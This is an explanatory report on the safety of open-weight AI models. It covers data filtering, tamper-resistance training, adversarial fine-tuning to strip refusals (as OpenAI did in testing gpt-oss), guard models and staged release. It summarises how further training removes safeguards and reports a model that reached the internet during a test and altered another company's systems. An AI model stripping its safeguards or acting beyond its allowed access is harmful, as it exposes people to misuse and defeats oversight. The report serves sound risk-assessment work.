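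The filter had two stages. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology, and the more than 90% of training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms passed. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter left out the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the material for the final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase kept nearly half of the documents that the strictest version removed there.

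The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model could get 46% of these questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test that scored each possible answer separately.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than one protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful material. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

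O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training (each step adjusts the weights once) on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. That is more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. Filtering would therefore also protect a company that might otherwise weaken the safeguards by accident when adapting a model to its own business.

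Ten thousand training steps is a small obstacle. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect attackers to find it harder to get good training material. The collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and genuine weapons material would probably be harder to assemble. But only one group has to pay for this, because if it publishes the retrained model, everyone else can download the missing knowledge for free.

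### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models performed well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the summary.

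How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a paper through a search tool can also read it, so the model may add little. But experts search more effectively than novices because they know what to look for. Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, so filtering could still make a model less useful to an attacker. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

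For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. The developer could train the model without the sensitive biology, put that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model use it only when answering trusted users. The developer could then cut off any user who misused it. Nobody can do the same for a downloaded copy, because its owner decides which documents it reads.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise facts that a filter could remove. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but do little about harassment or romance scams. Cybersecurity is also a difficult case because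 attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions, perhaps by making the models more familiar with biology vocabulary.

### The weaker result for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

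This is evidence against halving the data, but it is weak evidence about removing it, because a model may learn a fact perfectly well from half as many documents. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter flagged. Its list of terms came from the same project as its test questions, which may have made the filter look more effective than it would be against other threats. Its models were also small, and not especially capable for their size. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works probably depends on how developers do it. They add that companies rarely publish the details needed for a proper comparison, such as how much data they removed.

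Wallace and colleagues offer a more optimistic interpretation. If twice as much biology data made little difference to a model's abilities, attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. The researchers did not test this by restoring the documents that the company had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so could have improved the model further.

Results from 2026 have strengthened the case for filtering. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing abilities during training, cites new evidence that filtering material on biological threats remains effective under extensive hostile training. It also describes work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents gives a better balance between removing harmful knowledge and keeping the rest, and that the effect of token filtering grows with model size. *Shaping capabilities with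 token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents removes too much.

A related approach is to try to confine the unwanted knowledge to part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove it afterwards. According to *DETER*, this can work better than filtering when the labels on the training data are unreliable. The evidence comes from very small models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used models with at most 254 million parameters and removed knowledge of Spanish or ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. According to the paper, the method probably shares filtering's weakness when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

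### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful uses. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker training the model on harmful material, and then adjusts the weights to make that training less effective. After many rounds, the model should learn harmful material slowly while still learning other things normally.

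Developers of these methods usually report better results than independent testers do. Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In other researchers' tests, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps. The difference is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, which *Deep Ignorance* used, 300 steps would amount to 4,800 examples. But many methods failed within dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes current methods as easy to undo in minutes.

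One reason for the discrepancy is that inventors train their models against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can try others. Casper and colleagues report that defences which hold against one kind of tampering can fail against another. Attack settings matter too. *DETER* cites research in which stronger settings greatly reduced the durability that earlier papers had reported. It therefore tunes the attack to work well, then measures how much further training a protected model needs to match an unprotected one. This is more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict because it indicates the resources an attack would require.

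Differences between tests also make the methods hard to rank. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It provides a shared set of tools and uses them to evaluate 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

Methods that last longer tend to damage the model. Casper and colleagues say these methods often reduce its general knowledge and make its writing less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted further training poorly and harmed unrelated abilities. Such damage would also give honest users a reason to prefer a less protected model.

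Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that training can only do so much once a model has learned something, but they also suggest improvements, such as applying the methods for longer or during the original training. They are unsure whether any tamper resistance can seriously hinder misuse, since thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies how well these protections work outside the laboratory as a key gap in the evidence.

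### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing a model it cannot correct later, a developer can still try to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it before release as an attacker might.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's training tools to modify a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. One modified version refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. They also gave the model extra training in either biology or cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser.

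The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. For the biology comparisons, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Where possible, they also compared the models with human experts.

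| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | About level on two, slightly better on one, clearly better on one |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing; others not tested |
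| Hacking problems and simulated networks | No better on any test, and worse on most | Not compared |

The extra biology training improved the model substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking problems, any improvement was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

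OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought its release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss.

The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. But the training data was fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic, which makes it look safer. OpenAI's tests also reflect what its researchers could do in August 2025, and someone who has kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply better methods and tools as they appear.

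Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds, because a series of open-weight models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much risk. They expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to develop *Deep Ignorance*, considers data filtering and audits with full model access two of the most important measures for open-weight models. Such audits let outsiders alter the weights and test the effects, while ordinary tests only let them examine the model's answers. SecureBio's tests gave OpenAI some outside evidence, but OpenAI's own staff did the retraining.

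### Keeping some control over distributed copies

A developer can also distribute a model without giving users the complete weights in a freely usable form. One option is to put closed weights, usually encrypted, on a customer's own machines. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini model for customers' data centres. The developer can offer new versions, and if the system needs a key that expires, the developer can refuse to renew it. But if the network has no internet connection, someone has to bring in each new version by hand, and the customer may want to test it first.

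Phone makers can usually send updates directly. Apple and Google install small language models on phones and can replace them through software updates, along with any filters and standing instructions. In the exposure example, if phones installed the fix at a steady pace over 60 days instead of all at once, successful misuses in the first year would rise from about 410 to 1,000. The figure could be higher, because a criminal can refuse the update. These small models are much less capable than the largest hosted ones, which limits the harm they can do.

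If downloads are gated, the developer at least has a list of recipients. It can warn them about a flaw and, if the licence allows, require them to switch to a new version. The UK AI Security Institute recommends halting downloads of a dangerous model, which can slow its spread. It also suggests releasing a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete, though users may resist the replacement, as they did with Stable Diffusion 2.

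In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The device cannot produce an answer without the server, so the developer can change its part of the model or cut off a user. The two parts have to communicate for every token the model generates, whereas a hosted model needs to receive the request only once. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per token, communication alone would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer.

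A user might also be able to reconstruct the missing part, and the developer would then lose control over that copy. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily do this when the private part is small, but that nobody knows how the difficulty changes for large models. Keeping more of the model on the server should be safer, but it also removes much of the reason for splitting the model. Much of the existing research instead aims to keep users' inputs private from the developer, which could make misuse harder to detect.

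Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, which check for authorisation before running it. This could stop someone from running copied files on an ordinary computer. Whether the developer can later withdraw permission depends on the design, because a chip that never contacts the developer cannot receive the change. Hardware locking requires specialised, secure hardware, which Casper and colleagues consider a major barrier, particularly for smaller developers.

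The most ambitious option uses homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. The developer publishes an encrypted model but keeps the only means of encrypting requests for it. Users can hold the whole model but can't use it without the developer, who could turn users away and, depending on the design, check their requests first. But current systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Even the smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion, hundreds of times as many.

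| Arrangement | What the developer can still change | Main cost or weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights on a customer's machines | New versions, and access if the key expires | The customer controls installation, and the weights may leak | In commercial use |
| On-device model with vendor updates | Weights, filters and instructions on phones that update | Works only for small models; users can refuse updates | In wide use |
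| Gated download | Who may download next; nothing in existing copies | Applicants need checking, and recipients can share the files | In wide use |
| Split deployment | The part on the server, and access to it | Slow answers; users may reconstruct the missing part | Research |
| Hardware locking | Possibly permission to run the model | Needs special chips throughout | Early; suited to niche uses |
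| Computation on encrypted data | Who can send requests, and possibly which ones | Far too much computing for large models | Research on small models |

For powerful models, the two most practical arrangements are therefore closed weights on a customer's machines and gated downloads. Only the first leaves the developer any technical control. Casper and colleagues present split, locked and encrypted models as possible steps before a full release. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the complete model independently.

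After a model's weights are public, developers may still be able to recover some of the information that monitoring would have provided. A watermark in the weights can identify the model, and comparing the weights of two models can show whether one came from the other. These methods could help an investigator find the origin of a model used in a crime, or help a developer enforce its licence, though people can get around them with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute models to use them.

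### When the customer does not want updates

Customers may object to a developer's power to change a model, especially if they depend on it for something the developer disapproves of. In 2026, this became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* (2026), the model ran in Amazon's cloud for top-secret data, and military staff used it through Palantir's software. CNA's *Explainer-Anthropic's case against the government* (2026), which summarises the company's lawsuit, says that Anthropic had built a special version and loosened many of its usual restrictions. The company still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight,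 while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

In March, the department formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. It ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fitted this description, whatever Anthropic's motives.

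The majority also wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent national-security work that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had set aside a similar designation made under a different law, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider.

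The majority's reasoning about training would apply even if Anthropic could not have changed a model running on a classified network, because a company can add restrictions before it delivers a model or its next version. The decision gives vendors to the department a reason to promise not to add restrictions without permission. A customer that wants such a promise may insist on approving every update, which would also delay urgent safety fixes. It could also choose an open-weight model, which the developer cannot change.

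### Guard models for willing operators

Companies that run open-weight models can restore some of the flexibility of a hosted service by adding a guard model, a classifier that checks requests and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight guard model that takes a written policy as input along with the text it classifies. A company that discovers a new kind of misuse can edit the policy within minutes instead of training another classifier.

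A developer that discovered a problem with its open-weight model could also publish a revised policy, which operators could install without replacing the model or repeating their own training. This would remove one of the main reasons companies stay with an older version. Operators would still have to follow the developer's announcements, and a policy written for one product might block legitimate requests in another.

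An operator can save computing by screening exchanges with a small classifier first, as Anthropic does on its hosted service. But a guard model may miss an attack, and attackers can download an open-weight guard and practise against it without anyone noticing. Keeping the exact policy private would make such practice harder.

Like any other filter, a guard model has no effect on a copy whose owner does not install it. Guard models are more useful to businesses that host open-weight models for other people, because these businesses can use them to protect their services from customers who would not install one themselves.

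## Staged release before control is given up

A developer cannot correct weights after publishing them, so it has a strong reason to find problems first, and a staged release gives it time to do so. At each step, the developer has to decide who gets access, what to watch, and what result would stop the release or let it continue. Without a stopping rule, the developer can easily explain away a bad result. Expert testers told OpenAI that its GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

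### GPT-2

OpenAI popularised staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

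OpenAI published weights at every step, so it could cancel the next model size but could not withdraw the models it had already released. This made the trial riskier than one on a hosted service, though the early versions were also the least capable.

The delay gave outside researchers time to study the larger versions. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase suggested that publishing the full model would add little to the risk of convincing fake news. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that further training on extremist texts could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use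 alone.

OpenAI learned much less from the stages about actual misuse. It reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not see what people did with their downloaded copies. It had looked for signs in public forums, where a careful propagandist would be unlikely to discuss the work. OpenAI also lost some control over the timing in August, when two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

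### What each stage can reveal

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a more gradual route for today's models. Thinking Machines is an American company that develops the open-weight Inkling models and runs Tinker, a service for training models further. Under its plan, organisations that defend computer systems get early access to a model through an API, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Approved defenders can also train the model further, for example to build a classifier. Approved safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings to learn how its refusals fail and how capable it is without them. The public then gets a monitored version, which may show patterns of misuse before the company gives up control by releasing the weights.

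A service like Tinker is a useful intermediate step because customers can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is riskier than ordinary chat and closer to what people do with a downloaded copy, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using such a service as a trial will usually not want to block harmful training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the open model. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This may be too optimistic, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, especially if the developer has announced that anyone will soon be able to download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists time horizon among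 six attributes that developers should specify when describing possible attackers. A hosted trial will probably reveal little about attackers who can wait a few weeks.

A trial can also be too small. Suppose one user in 10,000 would discover a serious jailbreak during the trial. With 1,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that nobody discovers it. With 30,000 users, that chance falls to about 5%. Early partners may be more skilled than ordinary users, which helps, but they are less likely to attempt the kinds of misuse the developer is worried about.

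A release stage without incidents is hard to interpret. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted in the taxonomy paper, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Before a trial starts, the developer has to decide how much testing without a bad result would be enough.

Thinking Machines wants to widen access only when the evidence supports it, but has not yet decided what evidence it would need, how to allow for uncertainty, or what change in a model's abilities should pause a release. It plans to publish more detailed rules, including stop conditions. It also says that the stages need not end in publication, and that a model it holds back may become safe to release later as defences improve. But defenders need access to capable models to improve those defences, and every expansion of access gives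 more people the chance to misuse the models.

### Stages that keep the model hosted

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used stages to control who could use their strongest models and with which safeguards. Neither company planned to publish the weights. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this to security researchers privately warning a software company before making a flaw public.

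In June, after two months of limited access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. That earlier stage did not prevent the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension three days after its launch. Trusted partners can show what a model is capable of, but they reveal less about safeguards meant for other people.

OpenAI made a similar division in September with GPT-6 Astra. It limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and gave other customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests help assess the public version, but they are little help in deciding how many more people should get the restricted functions. To decide that, OpenAI would need to know how reliably it can identify legitimate users and what they do with the extra access.

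OpenAI and Anthropic can relax or tighten their restrictions at any time, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls those restrictions permanent. The article contrasts them with Z.AI's restrictions on GLM-5.3, which were temporary because Z.AI planned to publish the weights.

### Stages that end in published weights

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI gave security partners early access and sold access through an API and subscriptions before it published the weights on 28 August.

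The evidence Z.AI first published was mostly about what the model could do. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.AI gave for Mythos 5. It did worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified the results. Z.AI also opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it said its models had found, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity.

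Z.AI also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. These plans made sense for the hosted service, but Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control once the weights were public.

When Z.AI released the weights, it said it had done two more weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* doesn't give the results. It repeats the cyber scores from the announcement, so there is no sign that Z.AI reduced the model's hacking ability between the announcement and the release. It also says this ability developed faster than the company expected.

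Anyone could download the weights without approval, and the *GLM-5.3* record on Hugging Face showed about 442,000 downloads by 8 September, 11 days after publication. Many of those downloads may have been repeats or automatic, but Z.AI could no longer have contained the model if it had discovered a serious flaw that day.

The licence keeps a little control over large hosting companies. IT之家 reports that a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This rule could apply to the biggest cloud providers, but not to small companies like the one that was selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3 by September.

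Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying a model's weights. His employer wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the delay does seem to be a real change in practice. The delay's effect is less clear. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. OpenAI sells competing models, so it had a commercial interest too. Z.AI published the weights on schedule 11 days later.

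Announcing a target date can weaken a trial. It gives attackers a reason to wait, and it makes a delay look like a failure even if the evidence justifies one. A developer could instead announce the tests that a model has to pass and leave the date open.

Thinking Machines published a fuller explanation of its decision to release Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its staff tested the models on weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, and it gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The company then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that these versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models on weapons and cyber tasks.

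Thinking Machines reported on tampering before releasing Inkling, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Its test, as described, was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines mentions only training the models to comply, while OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines also published conclusions without scores, which makes the conclusions hard to check.

Thinking Machines based its decision on these tests, not on a period of monitored public use. That choice was easier to defend because Inkling was not among the most capable models, and people could already download models that were at least as capable in dangerous fields. The company accepts that it will need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

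Another difficulty is that a developer may test one version of a model as a hosted service and publish the weights of the next, as Meta planned to do with Muse Spark. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through an API on 9 July. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that an outside testing company's configuration error had let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that version 1.2 needs testing as rigorous as version 1.1's, and objects that the US government's voluntary safety reviews appear to leave out open-weight models.

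Months of monitoring version 1.1 would still be useful to Meta, particularly if the two versions are similar. But additional training can change a model a great deal. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, even though both use the same base model and all the improvements came from later training.

This result also matters for the decision to publish GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights and enough skill, data and computing power might be able to train the model to a similar level. Few groups have Z.AI's resources, so this is not an immediate danger from ordinary criminals. But a safety test of GLM-5.2 as released would have greatly underestimated what a well-equipped team could train it to do.

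### The green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues propose a framework for deciding whether to release a model's weights. It asks developers to consider four things together:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to the developer's
- what the most capable of those people could get it to do after altering it
- how well society could withstand the resulting harm

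Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards or train the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or keep the model hosted while evaluating the weights |
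| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a defined limit in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework relies on other parts of the ecosystem, such as distribution platforms, to reduce the harm.

GLM-5.3 is a good test because Tse and colleagues use it as their example of a staged release, though they do not assign it a zone. On 14 August it fitted the yellow zone well, because Z.AI had cited the danger of misuse, was withholding the weights, and had limited early access to security partners.

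The zone that justified the 28 August release is less clear. Full publication belongs in the green zone, which requires the risk to be acceptable for altered copies too. Tse and colleagues describe tests under hostile further training as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI may have run such tests during the additional two weeks, but its model card does not report any. The cyber scores it does report do not justify moving the model from yellow to green.

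Z.AI could reply that GLM-5.3 added little to the existing risk, which is plausible for finding vulnerabilities but less so for writing exploits. In Z.AI's own tests, an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 80.0% on CyberGym, only 4.5 points below GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scored just 32.2% on ExploitBench, however, so GLM-5.3 was a large improvement for people who needed a model they could download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint test by US and UK government institutes in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on a target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 is considerably better at writing exploits.

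The yellow zone could also justify the release, since it allows release in stages. But if the last stage is unrestricted publication, a yellow model becomes as available as a green one, and the controls that made its risk tolerable no longer apply. The framework would be clearer if it required a model to reach the green zone before its developer published the weights.

Another weakness is that a model's zone depends on an overall judgement rather than a score or formula. Two careful developers could place the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to choose green. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits with full access to the weights. These audits would help most if the auditors also judged the zone and published their reasons.

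### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the best length of a trial depends on what the trial can find. Suppose each month of delay costs c, because defenders, researchers and businesses have to do without the weights. There is a probability p that the model has a serious flaw, which will cause harm H if the developer publishes without finding it. If the flaw exists, each month of the trial has a probability r of revealing it, and the developer then fixes it. After t months, the expected loss is:

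c·t + p·H·(1 − r)^t

The first part is the loss from waiting, and the second is the expected harm from a flaw that the trial has missed. For illustration, let c = 1, p = 0.1, H = 100 and r = 0.4. These values are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Months of delay | Cost of waiting | Expected harm from a missed flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
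| 2 | 2 | 3.60 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.16 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.30 | 5.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 5.78 |

The best delay in whole months is three. The third month adds a loss of 1 but prevents 1.44 of expected harm, while a fourth would also add 1 but prevent only about 0.86. With the same values, a two-week trial would have about a 23% chance of finding the flaw and would reduce the total loss from 10 to about 8.2.

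If the possible harm were ten times greater, the best delay would rise to eight months. If the developer instead kept the model hosted and could limit the harm to 20 by correcting the flaw after launch, the first month of delay would prevent only 0.8 of expected harm. That is less than the loss caused by the delay, so the developer should launch immediately. This is one reason to test a model for longer before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service.

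The result also depends on r. With the original values, even the first month is worthwhile only if the trial has more than a 10% chance of revealing the flaw in that month. Some flaws appear only after someone tampers with the weights, which ordinary users of a hosted service cannot do. For these flaws, r is close to zero, so each month of the trial delays the release without making it safer.

The formula would then favour publishing at once, but only because it assumes the developer will publish eventually. It includes neither the option of keeping the model hosted indefinitely nor tampering tests.

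Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that ordinary use can reveal and a 5% chance of one that appears only after tampering, each with a harm of 100. With a hosted trial alone, the best delay is two months, for a total loss of 8.8. The tampering flaw accounts for 5 of that, which a longer trial would not reduce. If the developer also runs tampering tests with a 40% monthly chance of finding that flaw, the best delay rises to three months and the loss falls to 5.16. The tests would be worthwhile even if running them added as much to the loss as three extra months of delay.

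This example assumes the developer can fix whatever problems it finds. That is reasonable for many jailbreaks, but much less so for tampering, where the developer might have to train a new model without the dangerous material. If the developer is unwilling to do that, its safest option is to keep the model hosted.

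## How comparable open models limit the value of central control

A developer can repair a hosted model after launch, but the repair prevents little misuse if people can get the same help from an open-weight model. The value of a patch therefore depends on what other models are available to the people it blocks, and on how soon better ones are released.

### Marginal risk

A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk and estimates how easily society could defend against the increase. The last step is to state the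 assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because open image generators let people without special skills make pictures of a particular person. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too, with better access to their own systems.

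That second judgement dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no case of criminals using an open model for this purpose. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open-weight models can now write working exploits by themselves, so the judgement is a poor guide to current releases.

The result also depends on the baseline. A model may look dangerous compared with a web search but not compared with a similar hosted model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. An analyst who uses a hosted model as the baseline has to find out how well its safeguards work.

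### When small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much risk. Scores from the research institute Epoch AI show how this could happen. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Five open-weight models released between May 2025 and April 2026 scored 142.2, 145.8, 146.5, 148.2 and 151.6.

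No increase from one model to the next was larger than four points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. Someone comparing only successive models could have dismissed each increase as too small to measure. The increases total 9.4 points, more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A developer can reasonably argue that withholding its model would achieve little if a competitor is about to publish a similar one. This is a good argument about a single release, but every developer in a series of releases can make it, so it does not help a government decide whether the whole series is acceptable. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase in risk.

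A comparison made at release can also become outdated as people train the model further, so Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. They add that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

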